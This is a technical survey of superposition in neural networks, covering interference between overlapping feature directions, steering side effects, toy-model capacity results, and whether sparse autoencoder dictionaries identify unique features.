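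Vompa tested two iterative encoders on activations from one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B and one layer of the image model CLIP. The first, matching pursuit, finds one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next. The second revises all the feature values together. Replacing Qwen3-4B's activations with a standard autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with matching pursuit and 0.132 with the second method after 16 steps. On CLIP, both methods improved on the standard encoder. Better decoding can therefore recover information that a one-step encoder misses, but the results do not show that the models themselves decode this way.

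### Guarantees for sets of yes-or-no features

When features are either present or absent, we may only need to detect them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for whether thresholds can detect them on every input with at most k active features, when each feature is read along the same unit-length direction used to write it.

If feature i is inactive, its highest possible reading is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps with other features. If it is active, its lowest possible reading is 1 minus the combined size of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps. (If it has too few overlaps of one sign, we count the missing ones as zero.) A threshold can separate the two cases exactly when

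sum of k largest positive overlaps + combined size of k − 1 largest negative overlaps < 1

We can check this from the Gram matrix. For the three directions at 120°, every overlap is −1/2, so the condition holds for k = 2 and a threshold of zero works. Reversing a_2 brings back the earlier arrangement, where features 1 and 3 together look like feature 2 alone. The absolute cosines stay the same, but a_2 now has an overlap of 1/2 with each of the others, so the condition fails for k = 2. For features that are never negative, the sign of an overlap therefore matters as well as its size.

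If no overlap is larger than μ in size, the condition holds whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1. For the structured set of 8.4 million directions with coherence 1/64, thresholds detect every feature on every input with up to 32 active features. For a million random directions with coherence 0.117, the same calculation guarantees detection only with up to four active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that for equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions, the true limit on the number of active features is about 1/(2μ), which grows in proportion to √d when n is much larger than d.

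Most sets of active features are much easier to detect than the worst-case set. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' method detects exactly the right features with high probability for an average k up to order d/log n, if each feature is independently active with the same probability and the directions form a tight frame with low enough coherence. The method sets its thresholds at 1/2 plus the average interference, so mostly positive overlaps do not cause a constant error.

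Vompa proves a similar result when the set of active features is fixed first and the directions are then chosen at random. In the noiseless case, all n readings are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The number of dimensions needed now grows in proportion to k instead of k². For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with an error of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, this allows 26 active features. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa's closely related estimate of the failure rate approached the observed rate when failures were rare.

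The better scaling does not help at every size. With about a million directions at coherence 1/64 and a 1% chance of failure, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' formula for random sets allows an average of 16 active features in 4,096 dimensions, half the 32 guaranteed for every set. In 16,384 dimensions, with the coherence reduced to 1/128, the formula allows about 85, compared with 64 for every set. These are guarantees, so the true limits may be higher.

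The probabilistic results also assume that features become active independently and have random directions, and neither is true of real features in a trained network. If related features often occur together and have positive overlaps, their interference will add up to more than the formulas predict. Training might instead arrange directions so that common combinations are easy to read, but unusual combinations could still cause errors. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which could be misread by a decoder that relies on Christmas and December occurring together.

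Borobia and colleagues' test of 40 published weight matrices suggests that real dictionaries do worse than random ones in the worst case. For each matrix, they calculated a number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to have no linear threshold rule that detects it correctly on every input. This number ranged from 13 to 45 and was always 4 to 40 lower than for random directions of the same shape. This limit applies to the worst-placed feature on its worst inputs, which may never occur in real text. With more than d + 1 directions, however they are arranged, thresholds cannot detect every feature on every input once more than about d/2 features are active.

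### Using features in further computation

A network needs to combine features as well as detect them, and combining them can require more accurate readings. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes features that a threshold can detect from features that a linear reading recovers to within a small error. If the readings of two features are accurate, the next layer can easily compute whether both are active. If a threshold can only just separate the active cases from the inactive ones, a single layer may be unable to make that combination linearly detectable.

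Suppose two features have accurate readings r_1 and r_2, each close to 1 when its feature is active and close to 0 when it isn't. Then ReLU(r_1 + r_2 − 1) is close to 1 if both features are active and close to 0 otherwise. An error of 0.1 in each reading changes the result by at most 0.2. But if a feature's readings are only slightly higher when it is active, the sum may be the same whether one or both features are active. Overlap can therefore make a feature hard for the network to use even if the feature is still detectable.

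### What steering does to other readings

Steering adds a vector to h. If we add c a_j, the reading of feature i becomes

b_i · (h + c a_j) = b_i · h + c (b_i · a_j)

Adding c a_j to h changes the reading of feature i by c (b_i · a_j), whatever h was before. Feature j would cause the same interference if its own value rose by c. In the four-dimensional example, adding a_2 leaves the correct reading of feature 1 unchanged because b_1 · a_2 = 0. Measuring feature 1 with a_1 would show a change of 9, but only because a_1 is the wrong reading direction.

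If features are read and written along the same random unit vectors, steering one feature with strength c typically changes another feature's reading by c/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the change is about 0.016 when c = 1 and 0.16 when c = 10. Steering at ten times a feature's normal value therefore causes as much interference as 100 extra active features. In the earlier example, with 100 features already active and a threshold of 0.75, this would raise the number of false detections from about one to about 340.

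Choosing a different steering vector can reduce the total disturbance, but not below a certain limit. Let v be any vector that raises the reading of feature j by 1. Minimising the sum of squared changes to the other readings is the same problem as finding the best reading direction, with the roles of feature directions and reading directions exchanged. The minimum, averaged over the features, is therefore at least n/d − 1, or about 243 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Making v orthogonal to the reading directions of a few chosen features protects those features but shifts the disturbance to others. This is possible as long as b_j is not a linear combination of those reading directions.

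Errors in reading a feature also affect its removal. Subtracting (b_i · h) a_i removes the signal but also subtracts a_i times the interference. If the feature was inactive but its reading was 0.16, the edit gives it a value of −0.16. Setting a feature to a fixed value has the same problem because the size of the edit depends on the current reading. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also notes that a fixed value raises the feature on some inputs and lowers it on others, which is another reason to add a constant amount instead. The study adds one unit of a decoder direction and measures the changes in a fixed set of features in a later layer.

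These calculations describe readings at one layer, but a change's effect on behaviour depends on what later layers do with it. Small changes may have no effect if later layers don't respond to readings below a threshold, while a large change may push many readings above it at once. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore measures behaviour directly, separating the effect on the intended behaviour from the effects on all others. It tries to predict the size and direction of these side effects before any steering.

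Overlap can also make steering look more effective. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares autoencoder features that have many neighbours in similar directions with features that are isolated. Steering a feature that has close neighbours also activates those neighbours, and if they promote the same behaviour, a smaller steering coefficient is enough to produce it. A low coefficient may therefore reflect the combined effect of several features.

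*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that some overlaps reflect real relations between meanings rather than limited space, and that forcing related features to be orthogonal could distort them. For example, we might expect a text's excitement reading to rise when the text becomes happier. We can predict from the size of b_i · a_j how far the reading will move, but not whether that movement is an error.

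## Do trained networks hold more features than dimensions?

Small networks trained on artificial data can hold more features than they have dimensions. Language models very probably do too, but nobody has counted their features, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. The answer matters because the proof that feature directions cannot all be orthogonal requires them to be linearly dependent, which is guaranteed only when the number of features, n, is greater than the number of dimensions, d.

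### The 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features that they had defined themselves, so n was known. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the n values into d dimensions, as h = z_1 a_1 + … + z_n a_n, and then estimated each value by

ẑ_i = ReLU(a_i · h + c_i)

where c_i is a learned constant called a bias. Each feature's writing direction was therefore also its reading direction. Training minimised the average of

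I_1 (z_1 − ẑ_1)² + … + I_n (z_n − ẑ_n)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the network did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting them overlap, starting with the less important ones.

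The ReLU removes negative interference, as in the earlier examples with two and three directions. A negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it lowers the estimates of active features. Without the ReLU, overlap of either sign causes an error whenever one of the features is active, and these errors always outweigh the benefit of superposition.

The earlier example of two yes-or-no features on one axis shows how importance and sparsity interact. Suppose the features have importance 1 and I, each is active with probability p, and the network reads a dropped feature as zero.

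| What the network represents | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | Ip |
| Feature 2 only | p |
| Both, in opposite directions | (1 + I)p² |

Sharing has the lowest loss when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). This means p < 1/2 for equally important features and p < 1/11 if one feature is ten times as important as the other. Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a range of importances and sparsities and found sharp boundaries between the same three outcomes, in which a feature had the dimension to itself, shared it or was dropped.

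### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain these outcomes by treating dimensions as a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |a_i|⁴ / (sum over all j of (a_i · a_j)²)

This is the fourth-power score from earlier, which is almost 0 for a tiny feature vector. A dropped feature has capacity 0, and a feature orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1.

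Capacities add up to at most d. To see why, assume that the directions span the space and let S = A A^T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|a_i|⁴ ≤ (a_i^T S a_i)(a_i^T S^−1 a_i)

The first factor on the right is the denominator of C_i, and the second is the feature's leverage. Dividing both sides by the first factor shows that capacity never exceeds leverage. The leverages add up to d, so the capacities add up to at most d. This also implies the impossibility result, since the capacities of n orthogonal directions would add up to n.

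But features can have low capacity even when a network has not run out of dimensions. Under the dot product, the cat and happy directions have capacities of 1/2 and 4/5, even though two dimensions are enough for two features. Under the M that makes them orthogonal, both capacities are 1.

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions, the features' capacities clustered at a few values. Most of these values matched regular shapes:

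| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different groups of features often occupied orthogonal subspaces, so each feature overlapped only with the few others in its group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly specific to their toy model.

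Scherlis and colleagues also work out when sharing is optimal. If more capacity always reduces the loss, the network should use all d units of it, and a little extra capacity should reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity still reduces the loss by more than this common amount when the feature is nearly fully represented, and it gets none if even the first small amount of capacity reduces the loss by less. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, because otherwise the loss would be lower if one feature got a full dimension before another got any capacity.

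They solved this exactly for a network that estimates v_1 z_1² + … + v_n z_n² with fewer than n neurons. Here v_i is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent with an average of zero. The result depends on their kurtosis κ, which is the average of z⁴ divided by the square of the average of z². If κ is 3 or less, every feature is either dropped or has its own dimension. If κ is above 3, feature i shares when

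2λ/(κ − 1) < v_i < λ

where λ is the number that makes the capacities add up to d.

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and sparse features have more. Suppose a feature is active with probability p and, when active, is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p, so it can share dimensions only if p < 1/3. At p = 0.01, features share dimensions if their importance is between about 2% of λ and λ.

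### Other losses give other packings

In Scherlis and colleagues' network, the features that shared dimensions formed one large overlapping group, unlike the small separate shapes in Elhage and colleagues' networks. The loss can also determine whether features share. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues reported a lower loss than a network could achieve by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the others. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the training target mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. On the task without mixing, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that networks trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error spread each feature over five to seven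 neurons and handled all 100.

This makes sense because raising errors to a high power makes one large error count more than many small ones. Dropping a feature causes large errors, while sharing dimensions among features causes many small ones.

Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, go further by removing almost all the penalty for interference. They trained a network with no ReLU to represent 100 features in two dimensions. Each example had one target feature, with a value between 0 and 1, and some weaker features with values up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error in the target. In one run, when each feature was presented alone, the network's largest output was the correct one for 31 of the 100 features. With sparser features, it was correct for more than 50.

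Feature directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal if we only need the active feature to have the largest reading. Suppose the directions are 100 unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle. When one feature is active, its reading is always the largest. But its nearest neighbours are only 3.6° away, so their readings are 99.8% as large, and very little noise is enough to push one of them above it.

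Commenters objected that ignoring the inactive features makes the task too easy, because a network has to avoid false detections as well as find the active feature. Roe and Goldstein reply that real models may have a way to handle heavy interference, and they compare their loss to the cross-entropy loss of language models, which uses only the probability of the correct token. The comparison is weak, because that probability falls whenever the scores of other tokens rise. Their result is still a useful warning that the number of nearly orthogonal directions does not limit the number of features for every task. The impossibility result still holds, since 100 directions in a plane cannot all be orthogonal, whatever the loss.

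### Overlap can help when features occur together

Most of these toy models use independent features, but real features are correlated. For example, a text that mentions Christmas is more likely than usual to mention December. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, the networks gave them orthogonal directions if there was room and otherwise placed them close together. With even less room, the networks merged them into one direction.

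Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between correlated features can improve the estimates. Suppose two features always have the same value z, and both have the writing direction 1/√2 in a one-dimensional layer. Then h = √2 z, and reading either feature with its own direction gives exactly z. Half of that reading comes from the feature itself, and the other half is interference from the other feature.

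More generally, a linear decoder can recover all n features exactly if their values vary within only d dimensions, that is, if their covariance matrix has rank at most d. The impossibility result still holds, because the n directions overlap under every M. But the overlap causes errors only on inputs that break the usual correlations. On other inputs the readings are already exact, so making the directions more orthogonal would not improve them.

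To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and listed which of 10,000 common words each contained. They trained a network like Elhage and colleagues' to compress these lists. With 200 dimensions, related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms, formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The months formed a circle because each month appears most often near its neighbours in the calendar. A linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance, although no two of their directions were orthogonal.

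"December" also raised the estimate for "Christmas", while all twelve months together nearly cancelled out. Words connected with the Beatles depended even more on context. The network barely detected the word "Beatles" when it appeared alone, but other words improved the estimate in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". Related words could also raise the estimate when "Beatles" was absent, and the network used the ReLU and a negative bias to suppress these errors.

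These networks provide one of the few direct counts of features. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered 522 words, and a nonlinear decoder recovered another 4,073 that the linear one could not. Together these make nearly six features per dimension, counting a word as recovered if the decoder explained at least half its variance. That threshold is generous, and the network was trained only to reproduce its input, but its features were known in advance and had the correlations of real text.

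### What the loss of language models suggests

Language models have more features than dimensions by design if we count each possible next token as a feature, such as "the next token is *dog*". LLaMA-2, for example, has far more tokens than dimensions, so its output vectors must be linearly dependent. It is harder to establish whether the middle layers represent more properties of a text than they have dimensions.

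Elhage and colleagues argue that trained networks probably do hold more features than dimensions, because language models store information about a very large number of rare things. One example is people with a modest public presence, whose names appear less than once in a million tokens. Features this sparse are the kind that toy models place in superposition. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence, because they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initialisation and regularisation produced such neurons even though there were enough dimensions for every feature to have its own.

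Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for evidence in how a model's loss falls as its width d increases. They first varied the amount of superposition in toy models with independent features. When the networks represented only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the omitted features occurred. When the networks represented all the features with overlapping vectors, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is probably because the squared overlaps between many well-spread vectors average about 1/d and largely determine the loss.

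Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, to the formula

loss = C/d^α + a constant

where the constant covers everything that does not depend on model size. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of the loss that depends on size, compared with 50% if α were exactly 1. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

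The fit is consistent with superposition but is not strong evidence for it. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features, so they assumed that n exceeds d rather than showing it. They measured overlaps only between output vectors, where the squared cosines fell roughly as 1/d, as they would for random vectors. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the losses due to width and depth. They also mention theories that predict a loss proportional to 1/d for other reasons, such as many parts of a network averaging out their noise. Those theories mainly concern models that are large relative to their data. A better test would change the interference in language models of the same width and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

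Weight decay reduced superposition in Liu and colleagues' toy models but encouraged overlap between related words in Prieto and colleagues' toy models. The difference probably comes from correlations between features. Weight decay penalises the total squared length of the feature vectors. A network can reduce this total by dropping some features if they are independent, whereas if they are correlated it can shorten the vectors and let related features compensate.

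### Why dictionary size is not a feature count

Sparse autoencoders list a model's features one by one, and Anthropic has used them to extract millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025, *Superposition as Lossy Compression*). But researchers choose the size of the autoencoder's dictionary before training it, so the number of entries is not a count of the features the model has learned.

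A larger dictionary can contain both new features and new combinations of old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted directions from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionary had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary's directions and found that many could be broken down into combinations of directions from a smaller dictionary.

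Counting combinations of features as separate features can make n exceed d even in a model without superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents "French" as (1, 0) and "question" as (0, 1). A larger dictionary might add "French question" as (1, 1). The three directions cannot all be orthogonal under any M, but this is because we listed the combination as a third feature, and the model still represents only two independent properties.

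Bereska and colleagues propose a count that depends less directly on dictionary size. They calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−sum of p_i ln p_i)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. In toy models, the ratio of F to the number of neurons had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, F was no larger than the number of neurons, perhaps because the inputs were not sparse. So superposition may not occur in every network.

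F still differs from the n in the impossibility result because it gives little weight to rare features, even though a rare feature's direction takes up as much room as a common one's. The four unequal features above have an F of only 1.2, but they cannot all be orthogonal in three dimensions. If F exceeds d, the dictionary must use more than d directions, but those directions may still be combinations of the kind Leask and colleagues found. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no trained network with a published count of recoverable features per dimension that had been checked against a stated list. Prieto and colleagues' word networks come closest.

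### Features that fill several dimensions

The count also depends on whether a feature has to be a single direction. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of pairs of US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. It learned a separate vector for each of 1,000 cities. Two linear probes could read the coordinates from the vectors of cities they had not been fitted to, explaining 98% of the variance. Keeping only the coordinates in each vector reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. For this task, the two coordinates therefore describe the network better than 1,000 features that each represent the presence of one city.

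Latitude and longitude can be treated as two separate features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) look for features that cannot be split this way. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it divides into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A dog-breed feature with one direction per breed is reducible because only one breed is active at a time. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are usually both nonzero and are not independent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

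Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder directions that had high cosine similarity to one another. They found circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can use such circles to answer questions like which day is two days after Monday. Answering in effect requires moving around the circle. Engels and colleagues replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, despite having the weekday circle.

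The weekday circle, treated as a single feature, needs two dimensions. Treating the days as seven separate directions makes the impossibility result seem more serious than it is. Seven directions in a plane must overlap, but here the overlap reflects how close the days are to one another.

To allow for such features, we can replace directions with subspaces. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every vector in one is orthogonal to every vector in the other. If several subspaces are mutually orthogonal under some M, we can choose an orthogonal basis for each and combine the bases into one orthogonal set, so the dimensions of the subspaces add up to at most d. The impossibility result then applies when the features' dimensions add up to more than d, even if the number of features does not exceed d. For example, 3,000 two-dimensional features would need 6,000 dimensions to all be orthogonal, so they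 could not all be orthogonal in a layer with 4,096.

A feature represented along a curve counts as having as many dimensions as the smallest subspace that contains the curve. That subspace can have many more dimensions than the quantity the feature represents. For example, the curve (t, t², t³) represents one number but spans three dimensions.

Engels and colleagues revise the usual superposition hypothesis so that a model stores many more irreducible features than it has dimensions, each in its own nearly orthogonal subspace. But they found only a few interpretable features with more than one dimension. Such features may be rare, or their search may have missed those with more than two dimensions.

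## Can overlapping directions be identified uniquely?

Feature directions that overlap, meaning they are not at right angles to each other, may still be the only set that explains a network's activation vectors. Whether other sets would explain the same vectors equally well depends mainly on sparsity.

### Overlap and uniqueness are separate

Even orthogonal directions cannot always be identified uniquely. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, centered at zero. The activation vectors then form a round cloud in the plane, and any other pair of perpendicular directions fits the cloud equally well.

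Overlapping directions, however, can be unique. Suppose that exactly one feature is active on each input, always with a positive value, and that the features have the earlier directions at 0°, 60° and 120°, for which a_2 = a_1 + a_3. Every activation vector then lies on one of three rays. Explaining each vector with a single direction requires a direction along each ray, which determines all three directions. We could use a smaller dictionary by dropping a_2 and writing its vectors as sums of a_1 and a_3, but we would then need two directions whenever feature 2 was active.

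### The uniqueness theorem

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that the same trade-off holds much more generally. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly on every input, that every a_i has length 1 and that no feature value is negative. They also need three conditions:

- **Sparsity.** At most k features are active on any input.
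- **A well-spread dictionary.** For some positive number γ, |Av| ≥ γ|v| for every list v with at most 2k nonzero values, where A is the matrix with the directions as columns.
- **Rich combinations.** For every set of k features, there are inputs that activate only features in that set, and their values vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

The condition on the dictionary is half of the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing. It makes any 2k directions linearly independent, but n can still be far larger than d. If two directions have a cosine of c, γ is at most √(1 − c), so a strong overlap weakens the condition without necessarily breaking it. Real dictionaries contain strong overlaps. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on coherence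 from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, about 0.5 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and finds that published sparse autoencoders often exceed the limit for their size.

Now suppose a rival dictionary also explains every h exactly. It has n′ directions, uses at most k′ of them on any input, and is well spread for its own k′. Peng and colleagues prove that:

- k′ cannot be less than k
- if k′ = k and n′ = n, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their directions
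- if n′ is less than n, then k′ is at least 2k.

The argument also covers a larger dictionary with k′ = k. Such a dictionary must contain all n original directions, and its extra directions are never active. The theorem does not restrict a dictionary that has more than n directions and also allows more than k of them to be active at once.

### How the proof works

The span of a set of directions is the set of all vectors we can build by scaling and adding them. The proof compares spans in the two dictionaries.

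1. Choose any set S of k features and consider the inputs that activate only these. The rival explains each such input with some set T of at most k′ directions. There are finitely many possible sets T, and the feature values that any one of them can explain form a subspace. By the richness condition, one of these subspaces must contain every combination of values, so the span of S lies inside the span of a single T. Since S contains k independent directions, k′ is at least k.
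2. If k′ = k, the two spans have the same dimension, so they are equal. Take two sets, S and S′, that have only feature i in common. Their spans meet only in the line through a_i. The corresponding spans in the rival must meet in the same line. Because any 2k of the rival's directions are independent, one of them, b_j, must lie on that line. It has length 1 and its values cannot be negative, so b_j = a_i.
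3. Suppose instead that k′ is less than 2k. Link each a_i to the rival directions that add up to it. Any group of up to 2k features has links to at least as many rival directions, because the features are independent. Any group of up to k features has links to at most k′ rival directions, by step 1. If some larger group had links to too few, it would contain 2k + 1 features joined in a tree by 2k different rival directions. The features in a tree divide into two sides, with every join running from one side to the other. One side has at most k features but has links to all 2k directions, which is more than k′. This is impossible, so no group has too few links. Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, then lets us pair every feature with a rival direction of its own, so n′ is at least n.

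Peng and colleagues also verified their results in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer.

Richness is the most demanding condition, and it makes the exact theorem an ideal case. When k is 2 or more, no finite collection of inputs can meet it, because a finite number of points always fits on a finite number of lines. Step 1 still works with finite data if each set of k features has enough inputs with sufficiently varied values, but the number required can be enormous. If the rival has 1,000 directions and both dictionaries use 10 at a time, this argument requires about 2.4 × 10^24 inputs for each set of 10 features.

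### Why uniqueness needs no inner product

Suppose we multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix D. Then

Dh = z_1 (D a_1) + z_2 (D a_2) + … + z_n (D a_n)

Applying D to the vectors replaces each a_i in their sparse decomposition with D a_i, but the same features are active with the same values, and independent directions stay independent. For example, sending (x, y) to (x − y, y) changes the angles between the three rays, but there are still three rays, and the second direction is still the sum of the other two. The inner product affects the size of γ but not whether it is positive. So a model can have a unique set of feature directions even though no inner product is uniquely correct for it.

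The inner product matters again when a dictionary only approximates h. A sparse autoencoder minimises the squared length of its error, so stretching one coordinate gives errors in that coordinate more weight. A dictionary too small to hold every feature may then keep a different set of features. Researchers also usually measure a cosine to decide whether two dictionaries contain the same feature, and the cosine depends on the inner product. Checking whether the two features' values rise and fall together across many inputs avoids this dependence.

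### Persistent features in two embedding models

Real dictionaries are probably smaller than n as well. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, which they call the recovery principle. Take a dictionary with m directions whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It approximately recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C × (the summed frequencies of all features outside the m most common)

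where p_i is the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and C depends on neither m nor n. The result assumes that the dictionary allows the correct number of active features, that every feature is sometimes active without any given other feature, and that feature values are smoothly distributed.

This guarantee is fairly weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows like the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 5.7 times as many. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than guaranteed.

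Peng and colleagues tested predictions of the principle on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that people can search and compare texts. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on vectors from 90 million texts.

If small dictionaries recover the most common features, those features should also appear in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionaries had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing feature values instead of directions gave 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the other model.

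Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both collections. Across pairs of training sets, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched less often, typically about 1% of the time and at most 15%. Chance cannot explain the matches, since random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7.

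Agreement between the two models was much lower. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, and about 11,000 of them (8%) had closely matching values on the same texts.

These results are encouraging for the idea that the model determines some features, but they concern the final output of embedding models, not the middle layers where researchers usually steer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

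### Different seeds, different features

A direct test of uniqueness is to train two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on one layer of Pythia 160M, using dictionaries of 32,768 features and the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if a single feature in the other dictionary matched both its reading and writing directions with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features, 30% were shared.

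Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had descriptions that predicted their activity well, so we can't dismiss them all as noise. In a comparison of two seeds, one feature without a close match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

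Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. This is compatible with the recovery principle, which guarantees a growing number of features but, in the example above, a shrinking fraction.

Differences between seeds count against unique features if training gets close to the best dictionary, because several dictionaries must then be about equally good. Otherwise, the differences may only show that different runs stop in different places. Paulo and Belrose found some evidence for this second explanation, since longer training increased the overlap between seeds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The fraction of features that closely matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29%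 with 50 million, although even the smallest amount of data gave nearly as good a reconstruction. They also prove that the features will eventually match if training succeeds, but the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, which fits the recovery principle. Removing a set of stable features also damaged the reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

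Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same subspace. For example, a dictionary might cover the plane of the weekday circle with several directions, and rotating them all within the plane could give an equally good dictionary. The model would then determine the plane but not the directions in it. Their evidence is that the unstable features from different seeds occupy similar subspaces. However, the effective dimension of these subspaces is about 60% of the layer's. Any two subspaces that each fill 60% of a space must share at least 20% of its dimensions, so some of the overlap was unavoidable.

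### Low error with the wrong directions

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation vector exactly without identifying the features. For example, a dictionary made of the d coordinate axes and their negatives does this whatever the features are. When d = 2, it reconstructs (3, −1) as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, −1). The uniqueness theorem excludes this dictionary because the dictionary uses up to d directions for a single vector.

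*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder can have almost no reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. This result depends on several learned directions combining to reconstruct one feature. If the autoencoder could use only one direction to reconstruct an input with one active feature, that direction would have to be parallel to the feature's direction.

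Even when a perfect dictionary exists, training can also get stuck. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). One learned feature responds to both and reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2), while the other never becomes active. No small change to the weights reduces the error, so training stays there.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study autoencoders that use the same directions for reading and writing. They prove that the best solution is unique when features are so sparse that almost no input has two active at once, but that autoencoders generally fail to recover the features otherwise. In one of their examples, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The autoencoder has the correct directions but returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Both lists of values produce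 the same h, (0.5, 0.2), so no decoder could determine from h which list is right. This particular ambiguity relies on two opposite directions being active together, which cannot happen if a real network's directions are well spread, although a simple encoder may still get the values wrong.

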